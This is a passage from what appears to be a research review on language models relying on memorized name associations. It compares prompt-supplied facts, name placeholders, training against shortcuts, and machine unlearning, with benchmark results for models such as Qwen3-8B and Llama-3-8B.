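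Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the facts it needed but lacked the ability to reason through the question. But the lists seem to leave out some of those facts. They include candidates for a hidden entity when the question names the film, person or company connected to it. When a relation joins two hidden entities, the model still has to recall which candidates belong together. For example, it might have lists of possible actors and possible films, but not who appeared in which film.

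Given the profiles, a model has much less to do in TrapQA than in EUREQA. The question already offers two names, and Hu and colleagues wrote its decisive fact from the same profiles, so the model only has to look up one attribute for two people. In EUREQA, it has to choose from several lists in the right order, and one wrong choice can make the later ones wrong.

Jo's car wash experiment supplied different facts, telling the model that the user was at home and had a 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway. This establishes where the car is, but the model still has to infer that washing it means moving it. The model recommended driving in only 30% of attempts. On CORE-100, stating the constraint itself helped most in the models that had often missed it. Supplied facts therefore seem to work best when they leave the model little to infer.

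Putting facts in the prompt helps a model only while they are there, and does not remove the association. DeepSeek without reasoning made far fewer errors when the prompt included profiles, but it may still favor one scientist as much as before when it has only the names.

### What hiding a name costs

Another approach is to replace the name that triggers the association with a placeholder such as "Person X". But a name also identifies who or what the question is about, so hiding it can remove information the model needs.

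Using placeholders should do little harm if the text contains all the necessary facts, but it may still worsen performance. In the inference tests by McKenna and colleagues, placeholders weakened the influence of memorized conclusions in all three models, but the models also recognized fewer true inferences.

Replacing a name with another of the same type keeps some information about the kind of thing involved, but the new name can bring new associations. GPT-3.5 recognized even fewer true inferences with common real names than with placeholders.

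Hiding a name reduces accuracy more when the model has to recall facts about the person. ShadowBench measures this loss, although it was not built to test a remedy. In Maharjan and Liu's results, GPT-5.4 and Claude lost more accuracy on obscure people than on famous ones in every field. A user who hid every name to prevent shortcuts would therefore lose the most accuracy on obscure people. If the person is famous, an identifying description may work in place of the name, but it may then bring back the same association.

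### Training a model to ignore a cue

Training can weaken a shortcut. The clearest case is the 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which training on passages with swapped answers made a model answer from memory much less often on its training questions. This experiment measured a drop in use of the shortcut itself, while the evidence for Jiang and Bansal's decoys is only a rise in accuracy.

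Researchers can also use training to try to remove the facts associated with a name. Maharjan and Liu tried this with three machine unlearning methods. The simplest is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the selected texts less likely, whereas ordinary training makes its texts more likely. The other two also include steps meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B answered all the test questions about the selected people correctly when the questions left out their names. Afterward, it still answered 58.4% to 68.8% correctly, depending on the method. It also wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning in 89.6% to 93.5% of cases. Unlearning made the facts harder to retrieve, but the model could often still infer the name from a description.

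The training also damaged other knowledge. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on control questions, which the training should not have affected, fell from 100% to between 73.7% and 76.8%. Most of Llama-3-8B's apparently greater forgetting was general damage to the model. Its accuracy fell to between 35% and 40% on questions about the selected people, and almost as far on the control questions, to between 36.5% and 52%.
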